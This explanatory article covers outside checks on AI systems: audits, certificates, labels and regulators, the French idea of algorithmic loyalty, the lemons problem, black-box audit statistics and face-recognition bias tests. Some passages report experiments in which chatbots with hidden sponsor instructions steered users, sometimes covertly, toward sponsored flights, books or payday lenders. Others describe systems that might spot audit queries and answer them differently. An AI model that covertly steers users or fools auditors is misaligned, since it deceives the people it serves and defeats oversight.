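# Third-party audits, certification labels and regulators as checks on AI systems

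## What are audits, certificates, labels and regulators, and what is a loyal AI system?

Audits, certificates, labels and regulators let people outside a company check the artificial intelligence (AI) systems it makes. An audit is a systematic examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. A certificate is an outside body's written statement that a system or organisation meets a published set of requirements, called a standard. A label is a mark, usually on a package or web page, that stands for a certificate or the maker's own declaration. A regulator is a public body with legal power to set rules, demand information and impose penalties.

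Other industries had audits, certificates, labels and regulators long before AI did. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws its examples from meat, children's products, radio transmitters and amusement rides. Conformity assessment is the general term for how a maker or a third party shows that a product meets legal or technical requirements.

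Outside checks on software that ranks people or makes decisions about them are recent. *Modalités de régulation des algorithmes de traitement des contenus* (Pavel and Serris, 2016), a report to the French minister for digital affairs, found that testing and certification of algorithms by outsiders were still at an early stage. Ten years later, there are many proposals. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Miranda Bogen and co-authors, Center for Democracy and Technology, September 2026) lists audits of particular uses, private bodies that certify models, a government body that approves systems before release, and outside assessors who work within AI companies. California's 2026 law provides for independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that the state approves to assess AI systems. The proposals cover systems ranging from simple software with one well-defined use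 to the general-purpose models of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models.

### A hiring tool and six checks

Suppose a software company sells employers a hiring tool that reads applications and gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100. One customer, a bank, interviews the fifty highest scorers for each job. The company claims on its website that the score depends only on how well an application matches the job description, and that women and men with the same qualifications get similar scores. Neither the bank nor the applicants can tell whether these claims are true.

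Standards bodies sort those who might examine a system into three parties. The software company, as maker, is the first party, and the bank, as customer, is the second. A third party neither makes nor buys the system. Under *Conformity assessment approaches*, a guide from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), all three parties may test a product, but only a third party may certify it. ANSI counts a testing laboratory as independent if it has no interest in the product's supplier and shares none of the users' interests in the product. The scheme does not include the applicants, whose prospects depend on the system's scores.

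| Check | Who acts | Who usually pays | Document | Who may rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's own test | The software company | The software company | Test report, sometimes a public declaration | Buyers, as far as they trust the company |
| Customer's test | The bank | The bank | Internal report | The bank |
| Third-party audit | An outside auditor | The software company or the bank | Audit report | Whoever ordered it, and the public if someone publishes it |
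| Certificate | A certification body | The software company | Certificate that names the standard | Any buyer, and sometimes a regulator |
| Label | The label's owner, who licenses the mark | The software company | Mark on the product page | Anyone who sees it, applicants included |
| Regulator's inspection | Public officials | Mostly taxpayers | Findings, an order or a penalty | Everyone; an order binds the company |

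The company's engineers can run the tool on old applications and compare the scores of women and men with the same qualifications. This is an evaluation, a test of what a system does or can do. Carnahan and Phelps distinguish testing from attestation, the statement to others that a product meets its requirements. Somebody must review the test results and put their name to a conclusion. When the maker does this, the result is a supplier's declaration of conformity. Such declarations generally suit cases where a faulty product does little harm, the law punishes its sellers, or it can be taken off the market. A tool that decides who gets an interview meets the first condition poorly, and the other two help only after somebody has found the fault.

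The bank can also test the tool. For three months, its recruiters could read every application without seeing the tool's scores, then compare their shortlist with the tool's. The bank knows its jobs better than any outsider does. But it wants good staff at low cost, so a tool that rejects many strong applicants will look fine to the bank as long as enough strong ones remain.

An outside auditor first fixes the criteria, here the company's two claims, and then gathers evidence. In a black-box audit, the auditor uses only the system's inputs and outputs, for example by submitting thousands of made-up applications and comparing their scores. An auditor with inside access can also use non-public sources such as the model's internals, training records, company documents and staff. The audit report gives its readers assurance, which is justified confidence based on an examination they did not carry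 out themselves. How much assurance they gain depends on what the auditor had to look for. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology says its scope seems too narrow to have changed employers' practices much.

A certificate needs a standard, which can set requirements for performance or design. Carnahan and Phelps illustrate the difference with a water pipe. A performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and leaves the material to the manufacturer, whereas a design standard might require copper of a given gauge. For the hiring tool, a performance standard could cap the difference in scores between equally qualified women and men, and a design standard could prohibit using an applicant's sex as an input. The design standard would be the weaker safeguard. Besse, Castets-Renard and colleagues (2018) point out in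 *L'IA du Quotidien peut elle être Éthique?* that deleting a sensitive variable does not remove bias, because shopping habits, social media posts and location data can carry the same information.

If the tool passes, the certification body issues a certificate in its own name. Often a higher body has accredited the certifier, meaning it has confirmed that the certifier is competent and impartial. The publisher of the standard is not involved. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) does not certify anyone, though according to ISO's *How to become a certification body*, the public sometimes mistakes a certificate against an ISO standard for one issued by ISO. European Union law requires some products to be assessed by a notified body, a third party designated by a member state.

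The certificate covers only what is in the standard. Carnahan and Phelps observe that a standard meant to ensure a coffee pot won't electrocute anyone is inadequate if it covers the cord but ignores the heating element. Similarly, the software company could earn a certificate for information security, which concerns how it manages its data, but the bank would learn nothing from it about the scores.

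A label summarises all this so that an applicant can take it in at a glance. The US Environmental Protection Agency runs the programme behind the Energy Star mark on efficient appliances, which relies on independent certifiers. Other marks rely only on the maker's word, and the two kinds can look alike on a product page.

A regulator can open a case without the company's invitation and can fine the company for what it finds. In Green European Journal's *Protecting data without stifling innovation*, an interviewee from CNIL, the French data protection authority, explains that its tools range from educational advice to penalties. CNIL once served a compliance notice on the French Education Ministry because the online system for university admissions gave people no information about their right of access. Under EU data protection law, a company can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide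 annual turnover, whichever is higher. Regulators also require companies to use private checkers. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission requires third-party tests of children's products, alongside its own market surveillance, recalls, and civil and criminal penalties.

### Loyalty

Suppose the software company also runs a job site, and the tool adds five points for applicants who pay for a premium profile there. Women and men buy these profiles in equal numbers. Statistical fairness concerns how a system's results or errors fall across groups of people. An auditor who compares the average scores of women and men will find no gap, so the tool is fair by that measure. But the tool makes the company's first claim false, and it serves an interest the company has hidden from the bank and most applicants.

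A loyal AI system does what its maker says it does and serves those it claims to serve, with no hidden interest. The French word for this quality is *loyauté*.

The idea of loyalty entered French digital policy through online platforms such as search engines. In 2014 the Conseil d'État, which advises the French government on law and is the country's highest administrative court, proposed a duty of loyalty for these platforms. It defined loyalty as providing a ranking service in good faith, without altering it or using it for purposes unrelated to users' interests. Platforms would have to choose ranking criteria relevant to giving users the best service and tell users what those criteria are. CNIL later stressed that the duty to choose relevant criteria goes beyond honesty. An algorithm could work exactly as its owner describes and still be disloyal, because the owner is not free to choose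 any criteria it likes.

The French Parliament made loyalty mostly a duty to inform. *La loyauté des platformes* (2015), by the French Digital Council (CNNum), an advisory body, describes loyalty as a principle that requires platforms to be open about their behaviour, so that others can verify whether the service does what it promises. The bill for a Digital Republic then before Parliament contained a loyalty duty only towards consumers, and the Council regretted that it left out businesses that depend on large platforms. The duty would not have covered a hiring tool that one company sells to another. The Law for a Digital Republic passed in October 2016, and two of the decrees that put these duties into practice took effect on 1 January 2018, according to Soulier Avocats' *Guide pratique des nouvelles obligations de transparence et loyauté*.

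The same law asked CNIL to lead a public debate on the ethics of digital technology. About 3,000 people took part in 45 events during 2017. CNIL published its conclusions in December and summarised them in English in *How can humans keep the upper hand?* (2017). It named loyalty and vigilance as two founding principles for algorithms. Vigilance means that everyone from designer to user should keep questioning systems whose effects nobody can fully foresee.

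CNIL wanted the principle of loyalty to cover all algorithms, whether or not they handle personal data. It gave the example of a program that helps doctors decide on treatment, which perhaps should not be allowed to give much weight to filling a hospital's beds. CNIL also read "the users' interest" to include the collective interests of groups that data analysis identifies and of society as a whole, such as people's exposure to a variety of opinions. Collective interests matter for the hiring tool because, if every bank in a country bought it, one odd preference in the scoring could shut the same people out of a whole profession, although each bank would see only its own shortlist.

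Machine learning makes the concept harder to apply, as CNIL admitted. "Loyal algorithm" is shorthand for the loyalty of the people who design and deploy it, and the early discussions were about deliberate cheating. A system that learns from data, however, can discriminate without its designers' knowledge. CNIL responded that a loyal algorithm should not create, reproduce or reinforce discrimination even then. This extension is sensible, but it brings loyalty close to fairness, and English texts have used the two terms interchangeably. CNIL's English summary dated 15 December 2017 refers to a "principle of loyalty", while the same passage in a nearly identical CNIL version dated 26 December refers to a "principle of fairness".

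The paper by Besse and colleagues was translated the same way. Its French subtitle refers to the *loyauté* of machine learning algorithms, while the English version, *Can Everyday AI be Ethical?*, has "Machine Learning Algorithm Fairness". The French text partly explains this choice, since at one point it calls a decision loyal if it does not rest on a person's membership of a protected minority or on sensitive personal data. Elsewhere the paper adds further conditions. A human must answer for the decision and be able to explain it, and the prediction must be as accurate as possible in the interest of the person concerned. A reader who sees only the word "fairness" will think of bias tests, which the tool with the premium profiles would have passed.

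People already disagreed about who should check algorithms. CNIL recommended a national platform for auditing them, and the Digital Council had proposed a rating agency for loyalty with an open network of contributors. At a citizens' meeting that CNIL held in Montpellier in October 2017, 84% of participants wanted an independent body to run scientific tests on algorithms, as happens with medicines before they go on sale. But Besse and colleagues argued that no actor can claim to check the loyalty of algorithms on its own, so several are needed as counterweights to one another.

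## Why is a developer's own word not enough?

Even if the software company with the hiring tool is honest, a bank learns little from its website, because a careless competitor can publish the same two claims just as easily.

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show what happens to a market when sellers know more than buyers about quality. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car. Owners know whether their car is a lemon and buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them, so the average quality of the cars on sale falls.

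The same thing can happen with hiring tools. Suppose half the vendors are careful and half are careless. A careful vendor's tool is worth €100,000 a year to a bank and costs €80,000 a year to supply. A careless vendor's tool is worth €40,000 and costs €30,000. Both kinds would sell if banks could tell them apart. A bank that can't will offer the average value, €70,000. Careful vendors would lose €10,000 on every sale at that price, so they leave. Banks then realise that only careless vendors remain and offer €40,000 at most. Each lost sale of a careful tool wastes €20,000 of value a year, even though no bank pays more than its tool is worth.

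If a share *s* of vendors is careful, a bank will offer 40 + 60*s*. Careful vendors stay only if the offer is at least 80, so at least two thirds of vendors must be careful. With many grades of quality, the market can disappear. In Akerlof's own model, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and buyers value every car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner. At a price *p*, only owners who value their cars below *p* will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. Buyers will pay one and a half times that, which is only three quarters of *p*, so no car sells at any price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

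If careful vendors can prove their quality, their tools can sell for up to 100, so any verification that costs less than 20 per sale brings the lost trade back. But the check has to be hard to fool, because careless vendors have more to gain from passing it. A certificate would raise a careless vendor's price from 40 to 100, whereas a careful vendor makes only 20 on a sale at 100. If a third of the careless vendors passed, banks would pay only 85 for a certified tool, and verification would have to cost less than 5. If half of them passed, the price would be 80 and careful vendors could not afford any fee.

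*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this theory on 330 people. Each participant made 30 decisions, such as whether a photo showed skin cancer or whether a hotel review was genuine, and could hand any decision to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right about 90% of the time and lemons about 15%. Participants who knew nothing about the systems learned little from the feedback they got after every round. They expected too many lemons when there were few and too few when there were many. Accuracy labels helped people avoid lemons, even though a third of the lemons also had high accuracy scores. The labels raised participants' earnings when three or six of the ten systems were lemons, but made no clear difference when nine were.

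The experimenters fixed the price and changed the pool of systems after each round, so good sellers could not leave and no system could earn a reputation. The results support Akerlof's premise that buyers struggle to judge quality, but they do not test his conclusion that good sellers then leave the market. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) expect that conclusion to hold for frontier developers too, because a responsible company pays for safety work while a less cautious one can make similar claims and spend less.

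A developer can give its word in good faith and still be wrong, unlike Akerlof's used-car seller, who knows what is wrong with the car. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI developers cannot fully anticipate the risks of their own systems. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have found safety problems before release that the developers then fixed.

### Built-in conflicts of interest

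A developer may also know exactly what its system does and have reasons not to disclose it. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, compare digital assistants such as Siri and Alexa with doctors and lawyers, who have a legal duty to put their clients' interests first. Assistants have no such duty, though they appear to work purely for the user's convenience. Their makers often charge users nothing and earn money from personal data, advertising or sales, so an assistant may favour one shop over another without telling the user.

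The paper recommends that designers remove such conflicts where they can and show users clearly any that remain. It says a legal duty to declare conflicts would probably not be enough, because companies would bury the declarations in terms of use that nobody reads, or show so many notices that people click them away. It argues that the better remedy is to earn money from people's use of an assistant rather than from what it does for them, for example through subscriptions or by including it in the price of a phone. That removes the incentive to favour a particular shop, though a maker paid for use still has a reason to encourage more of it.

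In 2020 this argument rested mainly on business models. Researchers have since tested how readily AI models steer users when a company asks them to. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as travel agents, with hidden instructions that encouraged them to favour sponsoring airlines but did not order them to. Given a choice between a sponsored flight and another at little more than half the price, 18 of the 23 recommended the sponsored one more than half the time. Among the leading models, most of which now have successors, the rate ranged from 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus to 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to users who seemed well off and 49% of the time to users who seemed poor.

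In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on twelve models, including ten open ones that anyone can download. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, but only 1.0% of the time when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. Users can thus protect themselves quite easily if they suspect something. In another test, the user described money troubles and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest. The ten open models promoted the lenders in 958 of 1,000 conversations.

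Steering also works on people. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly marked a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then asked 2,012 regular readers to choose a book from it.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first, in neutral words | 26.8% |
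| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

The instruction to persuade had a large effect, while the chat format alone made little difference. Only 15% of the people who used the covert chatbot reported noticing any bias. Because the sponsored books were chosen at random, the experiment could not show whether people ended up with worse books. In a smaller experiment, which ProMarket describes, 265 people each received €15 to buy clothing on Amazon and could keep the change. Those who used chatbots tended to spend more without getting better products.

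Models can favour a product without being secretly instructed to. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 cases written by physicians, in which a clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of answers choosing that drug from 35% to 47.6%. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (Dubash and Friedler, 2026) found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rank their own company's products 0.2 places higher than benchmark results justify. This small bias could come from the training text without anyone intending it.

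Most of these experiments show what a company could do, not what companies are doing. OpenAI introduced ads in ChatGPT in January 2026 and extended them to 31 European markets in August. The ads appear below the answers. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found no publicly documented system that auctions space inside the generated text. According to The State of Brand, OpenAI has also promised that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, a principle it calls "Answer Independence".

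One outside test is consistent with that promise. Floodlight, a company that sells advertising services, ran 550 shopping queries and found that ChatGPT almost never recommended the brand that was advertising, according to Star-Telegram's *The brand ChatGPT recommends is almost never the one advertising*. This is decent evidence that ChatGPT doesn't crudely favour advertisers, but weaker evidence about the influence of other commercial ties, such as the licensing deals that determine which publishers' articles a chatbot can draw on.

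An ordinary user cannot check a developer's word, because a single answer doesn't show whether a chatbot named a product by chance or was steered towards it. For *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues asked several chatbots 117 real shopping questions, three times each. ChatGPT stated a personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of its answers that named products. The products often changed when the researchers repeated a question, and people who were not logged in could not see which model had answered.

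An assistant can steer a customer without saying anything false. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes an assistant that chooses its questions to suit a sponsor. It might ask how good a phone's camera should be, because the sponsor's phone has the best camera, and never ask about battery life. A customer who cares most about battery life can then end up with the wrong phone, even though they answered truthfully and the assistant followed their answer faithfully.

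### The limits of publication

If developers published enough about their systems, outsiders might not need to take their word for anything. Economic theory suggests that sellers will disclose voluntarily when proof is free, which Autor (2004), in *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, calls the full disclosure principle. Sellers of above-average goods prove their quality, and buyers then think less of sellers who don't. The best of the remaining sellers now have a reason to prove their quality too, and this repeats until only the seller of the worst goods has nothing to gain by disclosing.

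Proving a claim usually costs money, however. In Autor's example, an appraisal of a painting costs $5,000, and owners who value their paintings at less than $10,000 don't find it worth paying for. Makers of cheap AI tools could face the same problem. Companies also choose what to reveal. Erlei and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, note that sellers tend to publish favourable facts, delay or hide the others, and sometimes make a product more complicated so that buyers cannot compare it with alternatives.

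The principle also assumes that developers have no innocent reason to stay silent, but in frontier AI they often do. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers already withhold details of how someone might use their models to make chemical or biological weapons, and a full description of a safeguard could help attackers get round it. Some systems never leave the company, so the public cannot test them. Because developers with strong safeguards and developers with weak ones can refuse to publish for the same good reason, buyers learn nothing from a refusal.

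Outsiders can misread what developers do publish. Maier and colleagues first rebuilt the flight experiment using only the text of Wu and colleagues' original paper. They got a sponsored rate of 4.7%, where the paper's results implied about 65%. The model they used to grade the answers had reached its limit on text length and returned blanks. The paper did not mention that setting, though Wu and colleagues had not been hiding anything. A bank's personnel department is unlikely to do better with a developer's safety report than these specialists did with a paper written for specialists.

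The public cannot check a developer's claims when the evidence is confidential, so Brundage and colleagues want outside experts to examine that material and publish their conclusions. Several of them work for organisations that carry out such assessments, which gives them an interest in recommending this, and paid auditors also have conflicts of interest. These conflicts do not make the confidentiality problem less real.

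### Reputation, liability and competition

Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract uncertainty about quality, including guarantees, which shift the risk to the seller, and brand names, which let disappointed customers retaliate by buying elsewhere. Autor adds legal liability, and remarks that if nobody in a market were trying to solve the lemons problem, there would be reason to doubt that the problem existed. On this view, a developer with a valuable name and a lot of money to lose has strong reasons to be careful, and auditors would mostly add cost.

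Suppose every vendor in the hiring-tool market that claims to be careful promises to pay the bank a sum *G* if its tool turns out to be careless. The promise costs careful vendors nothing. A careless vendor gains 60 on the price by lying, but pays *G* if the bank finds out. If the bank finds out with probability *d*, lying stops paying once *d* × *G* reaches 60. If the bank always finds out, a guarantee of 60 is enough and it needs no auditor. If it finds out one time in ten, the guarantee has to be 600, six times the price of the tool. The same calculation applies if a court award or the loss of future customers replaces the guarantee.

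This kind of discipline therefore works best when harm is visible, comes quickly and can be traced to its source. Wu and colleagues describe how Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a refund policy that did not exist, which the airline eventually had to honour. The customer could see the loss and knew whose chatbot had caused it.

With the hiring tool, *d* is close to zero because a rejected applicant never learns that rivals got five extra points for buying a premium profile. The applicant also isn't the vendor's customer, so they have no purchases to withhold. Even customers may not object, and a company's reputation doesn't suffer when its customers are satisfied. In the e-book experiment, people who used a chatbot were more satisfied than those who used the search engine. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people who kept their book instead of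 taking a dollar fell by only about five percentage points in the groups facing persuasion.

Competition has a similar weakness, because it rewards qualities that buyers can compare. Aguirre and colleagues thought that loyalty could become a selling point, but noted that consumers have often put speed, convenience and price ahead of privacy and openness. They concluded that market pressure was unlikely to be enough on its own. Recent opinion about advertising in AI search is consistent with this. In a January 2026 Ipsos poll cited in EMARKETER's *Retailers are stress testing the economics of ChatGPT ads*, 63% of American adults said that advertisements would make them trust AI search results less. But an EMARKETER analyst doubted that users would leave ChatGPT in large numbers, partly because rival services would probably carry advertisements too.

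Liability depends on settled law, and much of the law on AI is unsettled. Aguirre and colleagues asked in 2020 whether a maker should pay when its assistant makes a clearly poor choice for the user. Six years later, Brundage and colleagues describe the legal standard of care for frontier AI as unsettled and report that some insurers exclude harm from AI. For the largest risks, compensation also comes too late. Many industries got strict outside oversight only after a disaster, and Brundage and colleagues do not want AI to repeat that pattern.

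Outside checks can make reputation and liability work better. Restaurants depend on their reputations, but diners can't judge the kitchen from the meal. The research that Erlei and colleagues review found that prominent hygiene grades improved kitchens' practices and drew customers to the better ones. In the hiring-tool market, an audit that raised the chance of exposing a careless vendor from one in ten to one in two would cut the necessary guarantee from 600 to 120.

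## What can an auditor learn from a system's inputs and outputs alone?

An auditor who can send applications to the hiring tool and read the scores can check some of the vendor's claims without the vendor's help. This is called a black-box audit. The auditor chooses a property to check, defines a measure for it, builds or collects queries, runs them, estimates the error in the result and reports both.

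### Choosing a property and a measure

Choosing the property to test takes judgement, because many systems exist to treat people differently. *Audit de biais algorithmiques* (Loubes, Rottembourg and Sourial, 2025) describes the software that phone companies use to chase unpaid bills. A single operator can have several million unpaid accounts, worth more than €100 million a year, and its software scores customers so that staff recover as much as possible for the time they spend. Some customers will inevitably be treated more harshly than others, so the auditor has to decide beforehand which differences would be wrong.

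Some claims are precise enough for a yes-or-no test. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a flight-search site that claims to list flights by price. The auditor checks that no flight costs more than one listed below it, and a single pair in the wrong order disproves the claim. The paper calls this a "Bobby" audit, after the British constable who checks parked cars against the rules.

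If the site promises only "relevance", there is no rule to check, so the auditor has to collect many rankings and look for whatever explains them, such as price, flight time or airline. Le Merrer and colleagues call this a "Sherlock" audit. It often involves building a surrogate, a model on the auditor's own computer that imitates the system's answers and is easier to study. This kind of audit could show that a site favours a business partner. American Airlines' reservation system, SABRE, once did something similar by putting competitors' flights on the second page of results. The same method could expose the hiring tool's five extra points for premium profiles, but only if the auditor thought to vary the profile.

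An auditor needs a statistical measure to test the vendor's claim about women and men. One is the difference between the two groups' selection rates, which *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) calls the demographic parity gap. Another is the impact ratio, which is one rate divided by the other. Besse and colleagues list several more and find no legal basis for preferring any of them.

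An audit's verdict can depend on which measure of fairness it uses, as in the dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Its maker said the score was fair because its error rate, 30 to 40%, was similar for Black and white defendants. The news organisation ProPublica said it was biased because, among people who were not arrested again, Black people had received high scores much more often than white people. Both were right about the numbers, because a score that is fair by the maker's measures will produce unequal rates of false alarms when one group is rearrested more often.

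### Collecting the answers

The oldest method is the paired test. A tester sends an employer two applications that differ only in the name, or in another detail that might trigger discrimination, and compares the replies. With software, the auditor can run a set of applications, switch the sex on each one and run the set again. If the tool always gives the same answer to the same input, even one changed decision shows that sex affected the outcome for that applicant. Besse and colleagues make this point about cases where too few decisions change to be statistically significant. But paired tests can miss indirect discrimination. A tool that marks people down for career breaks would give both versions of an application the same score, even if most applicants with career breaks were women.

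Auditors can also use sock puppets as paired profiles. These are automated users that build up a history on a platform. *Algorithmic audits of AIs* (Le Merrer, 2023) reports an experiment that simulated 5,438 YouTube users, each of whom watched five videos in a row, and collected 10.6 million recommendations. *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2021) cautions that sock puppets are at best a stand-in for real people.

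An auditor can scrape a website, using a program to copy what it shows visitors, but a small change in the page's layout can break the program. A programming interface (API), through which one piece of software sends requests to another, is easier to work with. However, the company decides what it offers, and the API's answers can differ from what users see. *On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes comparing these answers with scraped pages.

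Auditors can also use data donated by real users. For Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), 437 volunteers in four US cities put the same groceries from the same store into their baskets on Instacart, a delivery service, at the same time and recorded the prices. Almost three quarters of the items appeared at more than one price. Each shopper saw only one price per item, so none could have discovered the differences alone. Fortune (2025) reported that Instacart ended its price tests that December.

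The auditor would need an API or a customer's account to study the hiring tool. Applicants never see their scores, so scraping and donated data wouldn't reveal much.

### How many applications are enough?

Suppose the auditor submits two sets of applications, one from men and one from women, with the same mix of qualifications. The tool selects 30% of the men and 24% of the women. The impact ratio is 24/30, or 0.8.

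A rule of thumb in US employment law, the "four-fifths rule", treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign that a selection procedure puts a group at a disadvantage. The tool in this example has a ratio of exactly 0.8. An employer can still defend a procedure that falls below the threshold by proving that the business needs it. Besse and colleagues trace the rule's use to California in 1971. New York City's compulsory bias audits of hiring tools use the same ratio.

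The auditor also needs to know whether the gap could be chance. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of reporting a gap where none exists, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size, which statisticians call 80% power. These choices contribute the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 to the standard formula for the number of applications per group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76) / (0.30 − 0.24)² ≈ 855

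By a slightly more exact calculation, the auditor needs about 860 applications per group, or 1,720 in all. With only 100 per group, the auditor would detect the gap about one time in six. Smaller gaps require far more applications, about 3,550 per group to detect a difference between 30% and 27%. Matched pairs can reduce these numbers, because differences in qualifications cancel out within each pair.

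Even with 860 applications per group, the auditor can't tell whether the tool breaks the four-fifths rule if the observed selection rates are 30% for men and 24% for women. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of those rates runs from about 0.68 to 0.94, so the auditor can say that the tool selects women at a lower rate, but not whether the true ratio is above or below 0.8.

Besse and colleagues note that the rule and the significance test can also contradict each other. If a tool selects 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.67, well below the rule's threshold, but chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. If it selects 3,000 of 10,000 men and 2,850 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.95, well above the threshold, but the gap is statistically significant. Besse and colleagues recommend estimating the ratio with a confidence interval, which shows both the size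 of the gap and how uncertain it is.

### Regalia's four demands

Inria, the French national research institute for digital science, runs a project called Regalia that develops audit software for regulators. Its director, Rottembourg, set out in 2022 what a black-box test has to achieve:

- It must be conclusive, so the queries have to be statistically representative and reveal what the algorithm really does.
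- The platform must not easily recognise the queries as a test, since it could then change its answers.
- The test must cover enough of the possible queries to find any significant harm.
- It must be sparing, so that it doesn't disrupt the platform or take the auditor too long to compute.

These demands conflict. An auditor needs 1,720 applications to get a conclusive result about the hiring tool for one type of job. Separate results for fifty types of job would take 86,000, and a vendor would probably notice a customer who sent that many in a week. Paired applications are efficient, but thousands that differ only in the first name look like a test. Real CVs look more natural, but they contain personal data.

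Researchers have tried to use fewer queries by choosing them carefully. Rottembourg mentions the multi-armed bandit, a classic problem in which a gambler must decide which slot machine to try next. An auditor similarly chooses between exploring new kinds of query and returning to those that already look suspicious. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) applies this kind of active selection to language models, picking each new text from a fixed pool based on the scores so far. However, *Fairness Auditing* (2026) cites a proof that no strategy does better than picking queries at random when the model is so flexible that the auditor can assume little about it.

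Informative queries also reveal more about the model, so its owner has a reason to refuse them: a competitor could use the answers to copy it. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) suggests that the owner prepare a pool of queries that reveal little about the model and let the auditor choose among them. This protects the owner's secrets but lets the owner know roughly what the auditor will ask. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes earlier work that hides the real questions in a larger set, using a cryptographic technique that lets someone retrieve an item from a database without revealing which one.

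An auditor who suspects false answers has to use part of the budget to detect them. Le Merrer reports an experiment that compared answers from two sources under a fixed budget. The more accurately the auditor estimated the disparity, the harder it became to spot inconsistent answers.

### Gender Shades

The best-known black-box audit is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified faces as male or female. The companies sold the software through APIs, so the researchers could query it as any developer would.

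Lighter-skinned people made up 80% of one existing collection of test photographs and 86% of another, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a new set. They used the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they chose for skin colour and the share of women in parliament. A dermatologist confirmed each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale.

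The three systems were right for 88 to 94% of faces overall, but their error rates were below 1% for lighter-skinned men and between 21% and 35% for darker-skinned women. Only about 270 of the portraits showed darker-skinned women, but gaps this large are clear even in small samples.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. They also added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

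| Company | Covered by the first audit | Error, darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error, darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Error, all faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

This is good evidence that public audits can push companies to fix a fault. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the first audit when they announced their new versions. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence, because nobody had measured their systems in 2017 and they might have been improving too. The companies may also have improved mainly on faces like those in the test. Raji and Buolamwini had not given them the photographs, but the original paper explained how to assemble them.

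IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with the 17% the researchers found. IBM counted only answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, while the researchers counted every answer. An audit report therefore needs to state how the auditor treated uncertain answers, along with the date, the system's version and the source of the queries.

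Systems got better at guessing gender, but face recognition in general still made more errors for some groups than others. A 2019 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms and found that many wrongly matched photographs of different people 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that differences between groups persist in NIST's latest results.

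### A police face search in 2025

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a comparable test of software that British police use to search a national database of custody photographs. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned the test. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, most of them from agencies for actors and extras, and a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs. It ran 3,914 searches for volunteers whose photographs were not in the database, so any match the software reported was false.

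The results depended on the threshold, the similarity score that a photograph must reach to count as a match. At a threshold of 0.9 there were no false matches, but the software found only 92% of the volunteers in the database. At 0.8, searches produced a false match for 0.04% of photographs of white people, 4.0% of those of Asian people and 5.5% of those of Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. These errors mainly put at risk people in the database who resemble the person the police are looking for.

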